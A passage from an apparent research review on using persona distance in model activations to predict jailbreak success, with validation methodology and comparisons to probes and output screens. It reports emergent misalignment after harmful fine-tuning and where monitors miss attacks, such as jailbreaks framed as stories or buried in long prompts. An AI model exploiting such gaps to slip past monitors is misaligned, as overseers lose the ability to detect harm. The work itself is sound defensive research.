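where λᵢ is the variance along the *i*-th principal component. This estimates how many directions the characters effectively vary in. If four directions have a variance of 4 each, the ratio is 4. If one has a variance of 13 and the other three have 1 each, it is about 1.5. A lower ratio means that the characters differ in fewer ways, so persona distance has less to work with.

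In the final layer, the ratio was 10.5% lower after insecure-code training than in the original model. Averaged over all 94 layers, though, the changes in the insecure-code and secure-code models differed by only about half a percentage point. Most researchers measure personas near the middle of the network, where this kind of collapse may hardly matter. The result comes from one training run per dataset.

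In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) found that the training data affects what sort of persona emerges. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on six harmful datasets and asked each resulting model whether it was more like an aligned or a misaligned AI system. Models trained on bad financial, medical or sports advice chose the misaligned description 96% to 100% of the time. Those trained on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice always chose the aligned one, although they also gave many harmful answers.

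In a preliminary analysis, the direction for harmful answers was nearly perpendicular to the direction for describing oneself as misaligned. A reference persona built from an AI that describes itself as misaligned could therefore miss the second group of models. The harmful-answer direction seems a better choice, since classifiers trained on one model's activations worked well on the others.

Li, Dai and colleagues found less agreement between models. They extracted a misalignment direction from Olmo-3.1-32B after each of several fine-tunes. The cosine similarity was 0.77 between the directions from medical and financial advice, but −0.04 between those from medical advice and insecure code. Removing the medical model's own direction cut its misalignment rate from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction from the same model raised the rate to 15.3%. A reference direction taken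 from one misaligned model can evidently be wrong for another, even when both were fine-tuned from the same model.

The format of the data seems to be part of the reason. When the researchers rewrote the bad medical advice as code without changing its content, the resulting direction in a Qwen model had a cosine similarity of only 0.46 with the direction from the original advice. Format may also explain why Nadaf reports much closer agreement (0.90) between separately trained models, because the published models he used had all learned from bad advice in ordinary conversational form.

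**Evidence that the geometry is stable.** *Intrinsic Guardrails*, by Aneja, Mittal and colleagues, mapped personality traits in activation space and found that their arrangement was highly stable between aligned models and their misaligned fine-tunes. Vectors from the original model could also control misalignment in the fine-tuned ones. Removing certain directions, including one labelled "Evil", pushed misalignment above 40%, and amplifying them reduced it to under 3%. These effects are the opposite of what the label "Evil" suggests, so a tester should check the model's behaviour to learn whether a high projection onto a direction indicates danger or safety.

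Nadaf's experiments also suggest that the structure exists before fine-tuning. He ran the original Qwen2.5-14B on identical answers after two system prompts, one describing a reckless speaker and the other a cautious one, and used the differences in activations to define a small persona subspace. Removing this subspace throughout training on harmful data cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, while removing a random subspace of the same size had no effect. However, the model also failed to learn the narrow harmful task, so the intervention may have blocked the training more broadly.

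A vector that successfully steers a model may still give inaccurate distances between personas. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors early in pre-training that could still steer the finished chat model, although the vectors kept changing as pre-training continued. The transfer that Aneja and colleagues report could therefore occur even if the vectors' directions changed somewhat.

**Shape and position.** The two sets of findings can both be true if fine-tuning moves all the personas together. Suppose that the first coordinate measures distance from the assistant and the second measures malice, with an angel at (6, −3) and a demon at (6, 3). A menacing prompt is at (5, 2) and a milder one at (9, −1). Fine-tuning then adds (−3, 4) to everything. The difference between the demon and the angel is still (0, 6), so the trait vector is unchanged and the geometry looks perfectly stable.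 Distances from the demon's old position are another matter:

| Prompt | Distance from demon, before | From old demon, after | From remeasured demon, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menacing | 1.4 | 5 | 1.4 |
| Milder | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Distances to the old reference reverse the order of the prompts. Projections onto the old trait vector would keep the right order, since they all rise by 4, but any fixed threshold for danger would be wrong. This common rise is the model effect that a training monitor detects, so it can help identify a changed model even though it makes old persona distances misleading.

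Another informal forum experiment suggests that real models behave roughly like this. It compared role vectors before and after narrow fine-tuning in several model families and found that a single shared shift accounted for most of the change. A control model that stayed aligned also shifted, so a shift alone isn't a sign of misalignment. The shift wasn't perfectly uniform, as the default assistant often moved further than the other roles. Within each family, this was most pronounced in the most misaligned models, though each family had only three to five fine-tuned models. The number of effective dimensions rose after every fine-tune, whereas Costa and Vicente found that it fell in Qwen3-235B.

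To settle the disagreement, a researcher could extract the same trait and role vectors from one model before and after several fine-tunes, some harmful and some harmless, at both middle and final layers. They would then run a fixed set of system prompts on each fine-tuned model, rank the prompts by distance from the old and new reference personas, and compare both rankings with the attack success rates. If the old vectors rank the prompts as well as the new ones, a developer only has to rerun the prompts after each fine-tune. Otherwise, the developer also has to rebuild the reference personas each time, which can mean generating and judging more than a thousand answers per persona.

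## Overfitting and how to test for it

To measure persona distance, a tester has to choose a layer, a token position, a similarity measure and a reference persona. Existing research doesn't settle any of these choices, so the tester may try many combinations and keep the one that best matches the attack success rates. With only a few dozen personas to compare, the best combination can match closely by chance, even if none of them is related to danger. This is a form of overfitting, in which a method matches the quirks of one dataset and then fails on new data.

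Overfitting is much worse if the tester also fits the direction itself to the results. In Llama-3.1-8B, a direction has 4,096 adjustable coordinates, so it can generally reproduce the success rates of thirty personas exactly, even if someone replaces those rates with random numbers. A vector built from a reference persona is safer because its coordinates aren't fitted to the success rates. The tester still has other choices to make, though, and ten layers, two token positions, five measures and two reference personas already give 200 configurations.

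### The best of 200 useless scores

Suppose that a tester has 30 personas and 200 independent configurations, all of them pure noise. The correlation between any one configuration and the attack success rates will average zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.19. Let *p* be the chance that one configuration's correlation exceeds some value *c* in either direction. The chance that all 200 stay below *c* is then

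(1 − *p*)^200

This equals one half when *p* is about 0.35%, which for 30 personas corresponds to a correlation of 0.52. The best of 200 useless scores will therefore typically have an absolute correlation of about 0.5. It will seem to explain a quarter of the variance, with a p-value of about 0.003 if the tester doesn't correct for the other 199 scores. Requiring in advance that the correlation be positive barely helps, since the best positive one will still be about 0.48.

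The same calculation gives the typical best correlation for other sizes of test:

| Personas | 1 configuration | 20 | 200 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.13 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| 275 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.21 |

Adding personas helps much more than testing fewer configurations. For the 25 characters in Li and colleagues' experiment, the best of 200 noise scores would reach about 0.56.

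Real configurations are not independent, so the true figure is lower. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, and projection and centred cosine often rank prompts in nearly the same order. If a score fails at layer 15, it will probably fail at layer 16 too, so trying both is only slightly more likely to produce a chance correlation than trying one. If 200 configurations behave like 20 independent ones, the best noise correlation for 30 personas falls to 0.39. This effective number is hard to guess, but the tester can estimate the resulting noise level by shuffling the success rates, as described below.

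Large correlations from small samples are easy to over-interpret. In *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019) simulated pairs of unrelated variables and examined the correlations that were significant by chance. These false positives ranged from about 0.5 to 0.75 with 15 cases, and from about 0.2 to 0.25 with 100. A high correlation across 15 personas is therefore no more reassuring than a modest one across 100, because only a high correlation can reach significance in such a small sample.

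Cross-validation alone doesn't prevent overfitting. The tester repeatedly sets aside part of the data, fits the method on the rest and scores it on the part set aside. In *I Tried a Bunch of Things*, Powell, Hosseini and colleagues (2020) used cross-validation and still got spurious results from random data by changing their analysis settings in seemingly harmless ways. If a tester cross-validates 200 configurations and reports the best, every persona has been used to choose that configuration, so none is left to test it on.

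### Counting independent cases

Makin and Orban de Xivry define the experimental unit as the smallest observation that the experimenter can assign randomly and independently. In the test by Lu and colleagues, the unit is one of the 275 roles, not one of the 2,750 opening exchanges. Ten more exchanges with the demon would provide no evidence about whether the score works for smugglers.

How strong a correlation must be to count as evidence depends on whether the unit is the exchange or the role. If the 2,750 exchanges were independent, any correlation above 0.04 would pass the usual 5% test. With the 275 roles as the unit, the threshold is 0.12. The published correlations of 0.39 to 0.52 are well above both thresholds, and above the 0.18 that a search through 200 noise scores would produce. Lu and colleagues used the middle layer for most of their analyses, so an extensive search seems unlikely.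 They derived their axis partly from the roles they tested it on, but they used no harm labels to do so, so the overlap probably inflated the correlations only slightly.

Even 275 may be slightly too high a count of independent roles, because the list includes similar ones such as *ghost* and *wraith*, or *hive* and *swarm*. The simplest way to handle repeated measurements is to average the ten exchanges for each role and correlate the averages. A mixed-effects model, which estimates the variation between roles separately from the variation within them, uses more of the data but is easier to get wrong.

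Pooling two very different kinds of prompt can also create a correlation. Suppose that half the prompts are jailbreaks and half are ordinary characters, and that the two groups differ by *d* standard deviations in both persona distance and attack success rate. If distance predicts nothing within either group, the overall correlation is still

*r* = (*d*²/4) / (1 + *d*²/4)

which is 0.5 when *d* = 2 and 0.8 when *d* = 4. The score would have learned to tell jailbreaks from ordinary characters, which most people can do by reading them. Testers should therefore also report the correlation within each group.

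### Leaks

A leak occurs when information about the test results influences the score beforehand, or when something other than the persona makes the score look predictive. Leaks are more dangerous than chance correlations in one respect, because collecting more data of the same kind doesn't remove them.

The usual method for building a persona vector uses a judge to pick out answers that show the trait. If the same judge later labels answers as safe or unsafe, its biases will affect both the vector and the labels. For example, a judge that is too sensitive to menacing language will favour menacing answers when choosing examples for the "evil" vector and again when labelling answers as unsafe, so the vector and the labels will agree because of the shared bias.

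Lu and colleagues avoided the simplest version of this problem by using GPT-4.1-mini to judge whether answers were in character and DeepSeek-V3 to label the harmful ones. DeepSeek-V3 agreed with a human on 91.6% of 200 samples. Zeng and colleagues were more exposed to it, since gpt-oss-20b judged its own answers. They compared its judgements with GPT-4.1-mini's on answers from a third model and found similar trends for three traits, including evil. This is somewhat reassuring, but two language models may share a bias, so the test also needs a sample of human labels.

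Splitting system prompts at random can put prompts for the same role on both sides of the split. If a tester has five prompts for each role, they may use four of the demon prompts to choose the configuration and the fifth to test it, so a score that only detects demons will pass.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much a similar leak can matter. Fomin trained classifiers on activations from Llama-3.1-8B to tell malicious prompts from harmless ones, using about 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets. In ordinary cross-validation, where prompts from every dataset appear in both the training and test sets, the AUROC was 0.996. When he held out one dataset at a time, it fell to 0.912. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8 to 16.5 points.

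One reason is that each dataset has a recognisable style. Another classifier, using sparse-autoencoder features, identified which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time. Six of the datasets were entirely malicious and five entirely harmless, so recognising one of these was enough to label its prompts correctly. This wasn't the only cause, because accuracy also fell by 25 points on a dataset that was half malicious and half harmless. Fomin tried several standard remedies, including reweighting the examples and removing dataset-specific directions, but none closed the gap.

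Prompts for villains often contain the word "evil", run long or use a role-play format, so a similarity score may reflect those features instead of the character.

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found classifiers that relied on such cues. The classifiers read activations at the last token of a prompt and identified harmful requests with over 98% accuracy on familiar datasets. A simple text classifier that counted words and short phrases scored between 84% and 100%, usually above 95%. The researchers then made harmful requests harmless while keeping their grammar, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The activation classifiers labelled only 8% to 37% of these as harmless. When the researchers reworded these requests, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%, so the phrasing had caused most of the errors. Individual words also caused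 errors, as the classifiers wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of harmless prompts with alarming vocabulary, such as a question about how to kill a Python process.

Some of the other results may be better than they look. One classifier was 99.4% accurate on familiar data but detected only 7.5% of the requests in HarmBench, a well-known set of harmful requests. The 7.5% figure depends on a fixed threshold. If every HarmBench request scored slightly below the threshold and every harmless request scored lower still, the classifier would detect none of the harmful requests but still rank them all above the harmless ones. Fomin's AUROC of 0.912 suggests that rankings often transfer to new datasets better than thresholds do.

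Persona distance may be less prone to this problem than a trained classifier, because nobody chooses its direction to separate two datasets. However, a reference vector built from prompts containing the word "evil" may partly represent the word itself. A tester can check for this by adapting the bread experiment. Replacing "You are a ruthless loan shark who never forgives a debt" with "You are a cheerful gardener who never forgets a seedling" keeps the structure and removes the menace. The tester can also do the reverse, describing a villain only by what he does, without alarming adjectives. If the distance follows the wording in these pairs but the attack success rate does not, the score is detecting text.

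### A validation procedure

The main protection is to make every choice on one set of personas and test the result once on another. *Predicting recovery following stroke*, a study that used brain scans to forecast patients' recovery, calls the second set a lock box: *Predicting recovery following stroke* describes it as data that researchers remove before any tuning starts and don't examine until all the tuning is finished. For persona distance, the procedure could be:

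1. Group the system prompts into persona families. All paraphrases of a character belong together, as do close relatives such as the ghost and the wraith, and prompts written from one distinctive template.
2. Put some of the families in the lock box, chosen at random. Leave the reference persona's own family out of the test altogether.
3. Use the remaining families to choose the layer, token position, measure, reference and sign. Write the choices down, along with the simpler predictors that the score has to beat, such as one based on the prompts' wording and length.
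4. Open the lock box and compute the result once. Report it whatever it is.
5. Apply the same configuration, without retuning, to attack types that played no part in the choices, then to other languages, and then to other models. Report each result separately.

Step 5 requires the tester to state the configuration as a rule, such as "use the middle layer", that can apply to models with different numbers of layers. "Use layer 20" doesn't work as such a rule because layer 20 is about 70% of the way through a 28-layer model but 25% of the way through an 80-layer one. The tester has to rebuild the reference vector for each separately trained model, so only the procedure transfers.

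A lock box greatly lowers the score needed for convincing evidence. On 30 unseen families, a single configuration chosen in advance passes the 5% test with a correlation of 0.36, while the best of 200 configurations needs well over 0.52 to be convincing. But a small lock box gives a very imprecise estimate. *Cross-validation failure* (2017) describes the same problem in brain imaging. If the correlation is 0.5 on ten unseen families, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.19 to 0.86. On 100 families, it runs from 0.34 to 0.63. A test of persona distance therefore needs far more characters than the two dozen common in published work.

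When more personas aren't available, nested cross-validation is a reasonable substitute. The tester holds out one group of families, chooses the configuration using only the others, tests it on the held-out group, and repeats this until every group has been held out once. Every persona is then used for testing, but never to test a configuration that was chosen using that persona. The drawback is that the tester may choose a different configuration in each round, so the result describes the whole selection process and not any single configuration.

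### Controls and intervals

The tester runs a permutation test, repeatedly shuffling the attack success rates among the families. After each shuffle, the tester repeats the entire search and records the best correlation. These correlations show how well the search does by chance. They also account for the overlap between configurations, so the tester doesn't have to estimate how many are independent.

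A shuffling test should repeat the search on every shuffle, not only the final correlation. A study of nerve stimulation and brain scans, *Five weeks of intermittent transcutaneous vagus nerve stimulation shape neural networks*, included feature selection in its shuffling test, which made the results much more conservative. Only three subsets of the data remained significant. For these, accuracy on the shuffled data was above the 50% expected from guessing, and the researchers took the excess as a measure of overfitting. After they subtracted it, accuracy was about 7, 9 and 12 percentage points above chance.

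One test replaces the harmful reference vector with random vectors of the same length. If they predict unsafe behaviour nearly as well, the score may only measure how far a prompt moves the activations, regardless of direction. This is plausible because total movement was a strong predictor in the monitoring experiment by Nghiem and colleagues. A vector for a harmless but theatrical character, such as a bard, is a harder control. Many villains are theatrical too, so if the harmful vector predicts better than the bard vector, that is better evidence that the score detects malice.

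In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found brain regions that seemed to respond. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar result in BERT, an older Google language model. The researchers randomised the model's weights, which removed everything it had learned, and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. They then correlated the main components of each layer's activations with whether the review was positive. Several correlations were nominally significant, and a simple classifier trained on the activations also beat guessing.

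Correcting for the number of correlations would remove the first result. The second is less likely to be luck, because even a random network gives different words different activations, and a classifier can learn which words appear in good reviews. The equivalent control for personas is to compute distances in a randomised copy of the model and test whether they predict the real model's attack success rates. If they do, the information must come from the text, since the copy has no personas.

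Extracting the same persona vector twice from separate samples shows how much vectors can differ from noise alone. If two versions of the "evil" vector have a cosine similarity of only 0.6, small differences in the distance between personas are unreliable.

Confidence intervals should also account for persona families. In a bootstrap, the tester draws families at random with replacement, keeps all the prompts and answers that belong to each one, recomputes the correlation, and repeats this several thousand times. The middle 95% of these correlations is the interval. Resampling individual answers would give a much narrower interval, because it treats a thousand answers from one persona as if they came from a thousand personas. It is also sensible to resample the harmful requests, since all the personas usually face the same ones and might rank differently on another set.

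### Unseen attack types

Testing across attack types is a severe test of whether a measure based on activations generalises. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests, making 10,800 attempts with the unmodified requests included. The methods ranged from evil characters to coded text and fake dialogues. They recorded activations at the last token of each prompt in five open models and trained classifiers to predict whether the attack would succeed. Whether an attack succeeds is closer to what persona distance is meant to predict than whether a prompt is malicious, since many malicious prompts fail.

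They first tested the classifiers on a random split that included every method, and then held out one method at a time from among the most successful. The table shows the accuracy of the linear classifiers:

| Model | Random split | Unseen method, average |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 77% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87% | 62% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83% | 64% |
| Ministral 8B | 89% | 79% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 81% | 41% |

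Two kinds of more flexible classifier did no better overall on unseen methods, averaging between 48% and 76%. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features of the prompt, though they acknowledge that a universal feature could exist and that their classifiers might have missed it.

The random split contained equal numbers of successes and failures, but the unseen sets seem to contain every attempt by a method. No method succeeded more than 14% of the time on Llama 3.2 3B, so always predicting failure would have been right at least 86% of the time, compared with the classifiers' 64%. The low accuracy might only mean that the classifiers' thresholds were wrong for the new method, in which case they could still rank attempts usefully. Reporting AUROC for each unseen method would test this.

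Ball and colleagues found that subtracting one jailbreak's vector often blocked the others, which seems to conflict with Kirch and colleagues' finding. The two findings are compatible because Ball and colleagues compared requests with and without a jailbreak, whereas Kirch and colleagues compared successful attempts with failed ones. Most jailbreaks may shift the model's activations in a common direction, while the success of a particular attempt depends on something specific to the method. The shared direction would then be useful for blocking attacks but not for predicting which ones will succeed.

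More recent evidence suggests that rankings of malicious prompts can transfer fairly well to new sources. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, trained classifiers on several sources of malicious prompts and tested them on a held-out source. The AUROC was 0.93 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.96 for Qwen3.5-9B, but 0.74 for Gemma-4-12B. The Gemma figure rose to 0.93 when a short instruction after the user's message asked the model to classify the input. In the main experiments, the instruction worked about as well with the meaningless labels "A" and "B" as with "malicious" and "benign", so classifying itself seems to organise the activations. A similar instruction might make persona distances more consistent across prompts, though nobody appears to have tested this.

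These results concern what the prompt is, whereas persona distance has to predict what the model will do, so the failures that Kirch and colleagues found are more relevant. Persona distance has the advantage that no attack method shaped its direction, but there is little reason to expect it to work on attacks that involve no character, such as harmful requests written in code. Testers should report results for role-play attacks and other attacks separately, since an average could hide success on one and failure on the other.

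### Unseen languages

A threshold set in English will probably be wrong in other languages. The November 2026 study *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* examined Qwen3-32B in English and 30 other languages, grouped by their share of web pages. The assistant's average projection onto its persona vector was 47.0 in languages with many pages, 37.0 in those with a medium number and 20.3 in those with few. If a tester working in English had set an alarm to flag any projection below 30, the average default assistant in a language with few pages would trigger it without playing any character.

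The researchers found a similar failure with the Assistant Axis itself. They compared the default assistant with the English threshold for activation capping, the method Lu and colleagues used to hold models near the assistant. The default assistant was on the safe side of the threshold in English but on the wrong side in all 30 other languages, so the cap would alter ordinary answers in those languages.

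Noise in the vectors doesn't explain the differences between languages. The judge accepted 82% of role-play answers in high-resource languages as fully in character, 68% in medium-resource languages and 38% in low-resource languages, so the low-resource vectors came from much less data. But the pattern was almost the same when the researchers used all the answers without filtering. Two extractions of the Swahili axis also had a cosine similarity of 0.886, compared with 0.378 between the Swahili and English axes. A language model translated all the prompts and no native speakers checked them, so poor translation could still account for part of the difference.

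The low projections may also reflect a real risk, because earlier research found that models are easier to jailbreak in low-resource languages. If the default state in these languages is already closer to role-play, a weaker jailbreak attempt might be enough to produce harmful answers. Even so, if nearly every Swahili prompt sets off the alarm, the tester can't use it to identify the dangerous ones.

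The direction seems to transfer across languages better than the threshold. In nine languages, the researchers steered the model away from the assistant during a role-play jailbreak, using either the language's own axis or the English one. The language's own axis raised the rate of harmful answers by 2.1 percentage points more than the English axis did. Because this evidence comes from steering, it doesn't establish that English distances would rank prompts correctly in Thai or Swahili. A reasonable first test would be to measure each prompt's distance from the default assistant in the same language, divide it by the typical spread of distances in that language, and compare the resulting ranking with attack success rates in that language.

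Passing all these tests doesn't validate a score permanently. If a tester changes the method after seeing results on the lock-box personas, those personas become part of the tuning data, and the next version needs to be tested on new ones. A score can also stop tracking behaviour once developers use it as a target, because they may find ways to improve the score without making the model safer.

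## Comparing and combining persona distance with output screening

Even if persona distance predicts attack success rates on unseen personas, it may not be worth computing, because sampling a few answers or reading the prompts might predict them equally well. Nobody appears to have compared all three methods on system prompts, but researchers have compared activations with output screens and text classifiers on related tasks. Their results help with designing the comparison and combining the methods.

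### Designing a fair comparison

Each method should forecast the attack success rate in a large sample of answers to the same unseen prompts. The output screen must not use any of those answers. If the tester measures the rate from 300 answers per prompt and gives the screen 30 of them, those 30 may happen to include unusually many unsafe answers. That would raise both the screen's forecast and the measured rate, so the screen would look more accurate than it is.

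The methods should also use the same amount of compute. Lu and colleagues built a reference vector from 1,200 answers, which comes to only 0.12 answers per prompt if the tester uses the vector on 10,000 prompts. Measuring each new prompt takes one pass through the model with no generated text, which uses less compute than sampling an answer. The distance should therefore be compared with a screen of about one answer per prompt, which would catch a prompt with a 1% unsafe rate only one time in a hundred. Some distances need more compute. Xu and colleagues measured each persona over its answers to 40 questions, so their method should be compared with a screen of 40 answers, which would catch the same prompt about one time in three.

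Beating a single sampled answer is an easy test, and many testers can afford more. The comparison should therefore cover several budgets, such as 1, 10, 100 and 300 answers per prompt, and check whether adding the distance improves the forecast at each. A simple way to add it is to treat the distance as a number of extra answers. If the distance alone predicts an unsafe rate of μ, and *u* of *k* sampled answers are unsafe, the combined estimate is

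(*m*μ + *u*) / (*m* + *k*)

Here *m* is the number of sampled answers that the distance counts for, which the tester estimates on the tuning personas. With μ = 2% and *m* = 50, ten safe answers give an estimate of 1.7%, whereas sampling alone gives 0%. After 300 safe answers, the combined estimate is 0.3%. If the best value of *m* is close to zero, the distance adds nothing to sampling.

### What the text reveals without activations

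A tester can also predict danger from a prompt's wording, either with a classifier trained on prompts with known attack success rates or by comparing the prompt's text embedding with those of descriptions of harmful characters. A danger ranking from another model is also worth including, since such rankings transfer fairly well between models when system prompts set the characters.

A fair test compares methods that had the same training. Embedding distance is the closest match for persona distance, because neither is fitted to attack success rates. A text classifier trained on hundreds of measured rates should be compared with a probe (a simple classifier that takes activations as input) trained on the same rates.

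Text might account for much of what persona distance measures, since embeddings of user messages explained 53% to 77% of the variance in the Assistant Axis positions that Lu and colleagues measured. The rest could be noise, or it could be what makes the activations useful. Let *R*² be the share of a score's variance that the text explains, and *r* the score's correlation with the rate of harmful answers. If the rest is pure noise, the part of the score that the text explains has a correlation with harm of

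*r* / √*R*²

Suppose, for illustration, that the persona score has a correlation of *r* = 0.45 with harm and that text embeddings explain 65% of the score's variance (*R*² = 0.65). If only the explained part were related to harm, that part would have a correlation of 0.56 with harm, and a tester would do better to predict the score from the text than to measure it. If only the unexplained part were related to harm, that part would have a correlation of 0.76, and the score predicted from the text would not help predict harm. Lu and colleagues ran the embedding analysis on ordinary conversations and the harm test on role prompts, so their results don't show which case is closer to the truth. A tester could find out by predicting harm from the embeddings alone, then adding the measured score and checking whether the prediction improves.

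The activations at the end of a prompt depend only on the prompt and the model, so any information they add to the prompt's text must come from the model. A text-only score gives the same forecast for every model, so it can't explain why identical prompts became much more dangerous on Llama-3.1-8B after training on an evil character. Activations should have the clearest advantage over text-only scores in tests that cover several models, or one model before and after fine-tuning.

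*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) offers a good design for such a test, though its subject is whether activations predict later events in a story. The study used the same stories, data splits and fitting procedure for activations and text embeddings, and ended the embedded text at the exact character where it read the activations. The embeddings had 3,072 dimensions, to reduce the activations' advantage in size. To pass, the activations had to beat two different text representations after a correction for multiple tests. Passing would show only that activations beat those two representations, since a better embedding might do as well.

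How much activations add to a text classifier can depend heavily on the choice of prompts. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on activations from four base models to detect unsafe requests. The training set, XSTest, has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones that deliberately share alarming words. On types of prompt left out of training, the probes had AUROCs of 0.878 to 0.931, compared with 0.728 for the best text-only classifier. On OR-Bench, a separate set of prompts, the probes fell to between 0.669 and 0.840 and the text classifier to 0.640. The probe for Llama-3.1-8B led the text classifier by only 0.03 on that set.

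The text classifier counted short sequences of characters and learned from only 450 prompts, so a modern embedding would be a stronger baseline. A test of persona distance should also include personas whose descriptions poorly predict how dangerous they are, such as the conscientious, agreeable and calm one on Gemma.

### Outputs and geometry for 53 traits

Zeng and colleagues came closest to comparing an output screen with the geometry of persona vectors, though they screened traits, not prompts. They sorted traits into natural traits, which the model already shows; steerable traits, which it shows more when steered; and intractable traits, which the usual method couldn't bring out. They assigned these labels by steering each trait at several layers and six strengths, including zero, and judging the answers.

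Their lower-compute screen used only unsteered answers to 20 to 40 questions. It labelled a trait natural if the answers scored at least 70 out of 100, intractable if the model refused to produce examples, and steerable otherwise. It gave the same label as the full procedure for 92.5% of traits in Qwen3-8B and 88.5% in gpt-oss-20b. Always guessing the most common label would have been right for 53% and 56% of traits, respectively.

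By comparison, the geometry of the persona vectors gave rank correlations of about 0.6, and Zeng and colleagues recommend screening outputs first.

The prediction target was whether steering could amplify a trait, not whether a system prompt leads to harmful answers, so the result doesn't show that outputs also predict jailbreaks better than activations do. The two results also use different metrics. If both variables follow bell curves, a rank correlation of 0.6 means putting about 71% of pairs in the right order, which can't be compared directly with 92.5% agreement on labels.

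The comparison also favours the output screen because the unsteered score, which the screen uses, is one of the two criteria that define the correct labels. A natural trait must score at least 70 without steering and gain no more than 10 points from it. A steerable trait must score below 70 without steering and gain at least 10 points. By these rules, a trait that scores below 70 can't be natural, yet nine of the screen's ten errors were natural traits that it had labelled steerable. Perhaps the screen and the full procedure used different samples of unsteered answers.

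The advice to start with outputs also depends on how much work the alternative takes. Screening outputs takes less work than building a separate vector for each new trait, but persona distance uses one reference vector for every prompt.

### Probes compared with text classifiers

Research on monitoring chatbots provides more direct comparisons between activations and classifiers that read text. Most of these studies try to detect dangerous requests rather than predict whether the model will comply with them. Their probes are also trained on labelled examples, so they probably perform better than persona distance would. Fomin found that a Mahalanobis distance that needed no such training was 5.8 percentage points less accurate than a trained probe on unseen datasets.

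Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, compared probes with Gemini models prompted to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The test included jailbreaks and prompts that hid an attack inside a long body of code, neither of which the probes had seen in training. It also included requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. The overall error in the table combines missed attacks and false alarms, and weights false alarms in ordinary traffic most heavily.

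| Monitor | Overall error | Jailbreaks missed | Attacks in stories missed | Attacks in long prompts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.0% | 8.7% | 20.7% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2% | 10.6% | 33.9% | 13.4% |
| Selected probe | 2.6% | 2.4% | 42.5% | 3.0% |
| Simple linear probe | 6.2% | 70.5% | 47.6% | 99.1% |

The selected probe nearly matched the language models overall and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. It was better on the jailbreaks but missed about twice as many of the story attacks as Gemini 2.5 Flash did. This is a concern for persona distance because role-play prompts are often stories too.

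The simple linear probe is most similar to persona distance, since it averages over the prompt's tokens and measures along one direction. It missed 99% of attacks in long prompts, where averaging dilutes the signal from the few dangerous tokens. Taking the highest value of a moving average reduced the misses to 1.7%, but it also flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about cybersecurity. Measuring at the last token avoids the averaging, but should still be tested on long system prompts.

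*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) tested probes on conversations in which a bad answer could cause serious harm, such as those about medical problems. At a 1% false alarm rate, the best probe caught 43% of these conversations and the best language model caught 55%. Individual words caused some of the probe's mistakes. For example, it flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit, but stopped flagging it when the researchers removed the word "emergency".

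Fomin's results show that the ranking of methods can change with the type of attack. Fomin compared a probe on Llama-3.1-8B, tested on datasets left out of its training, with Llama Guard, which reads only the text. The probe caught 59.5% of jailbreaks at a false alarm rate of 3.7%, while Llama Guard caught 28.9% at a rate of 3.0%. Llama Guard did better on plain harmful requests, catching 97.4% compared with 64.7% for the probe.

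A text-based alternative to persona distance can also perform badly because its instructions are poor. Fomin had Llama-3.1-8B itself judge prompts under four sets of instructions. The lowest detection rate for attacks hidden in material such as emails was 11%, with a false alarm rate of 1.4%, and the highest was 93%, with a false alarm rate of 18.9%. Testers should therefore tune the alternatives as carefully as they tune persona distance.

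It is also unclear whether probes are more reliable on larger models. Wang and colleagues trained probes on models with 4 to 72 billion parameters and found that the probes' performance on unseen harmful requests did not consistently improve with model size.

The large compute savings in these studies assume that the model is already processing the conversation, so getting its activations takes no extra compute. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model, with almost no added compute. A tester who screens system prompts before deployment has to run the model just to get the activations. One pass per prompt still takes far less compute than generating 300 answers, but it may take more than running a small text classifier.

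Probes and text classifiers often make different mistakes, so using both can work better than using either alone. McKenzie and colleagues sent the cases with the least certain probe scores to a language model and averaged the two scores. This usually matched the accuracy of the language model alone with a half to a third of the compute. Kramár and colleagues passed only about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash and got a lower error than with either method alone, though the uncertainty was large.

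*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a study of jailbreak defences for Claude, reports that a probe paired with a small text classifier resisted attacks better than a pair of text classifiers that used more compute. The errors of the probe and the small classifier were more independent than those of the two text classifiers. If two detectors each miss 20% of attacks, both will miss 4% if their errors are independent, but 20% if they always miss the same attacks. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that this two-stage system adds about 1% to the compute needed to run the model, compared with 23.7% for its predecessor.

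### A combined procedure

For system prompts, the natural combination is to compute the persona distance for every prompt and then sample answers mainly from those near the harmful reference. Suppose that a tester has 10,000 prompts and counts a prompt as unsafe if at least 1% of its answers are unsafe. Suppose also that 1% of the prompts are unsafe, and that the distance flags 80% of the unsafe prompts and 10% of the safe ones:

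| | Unsafe | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 990 | 1,070 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 8,910 | 8,930 |
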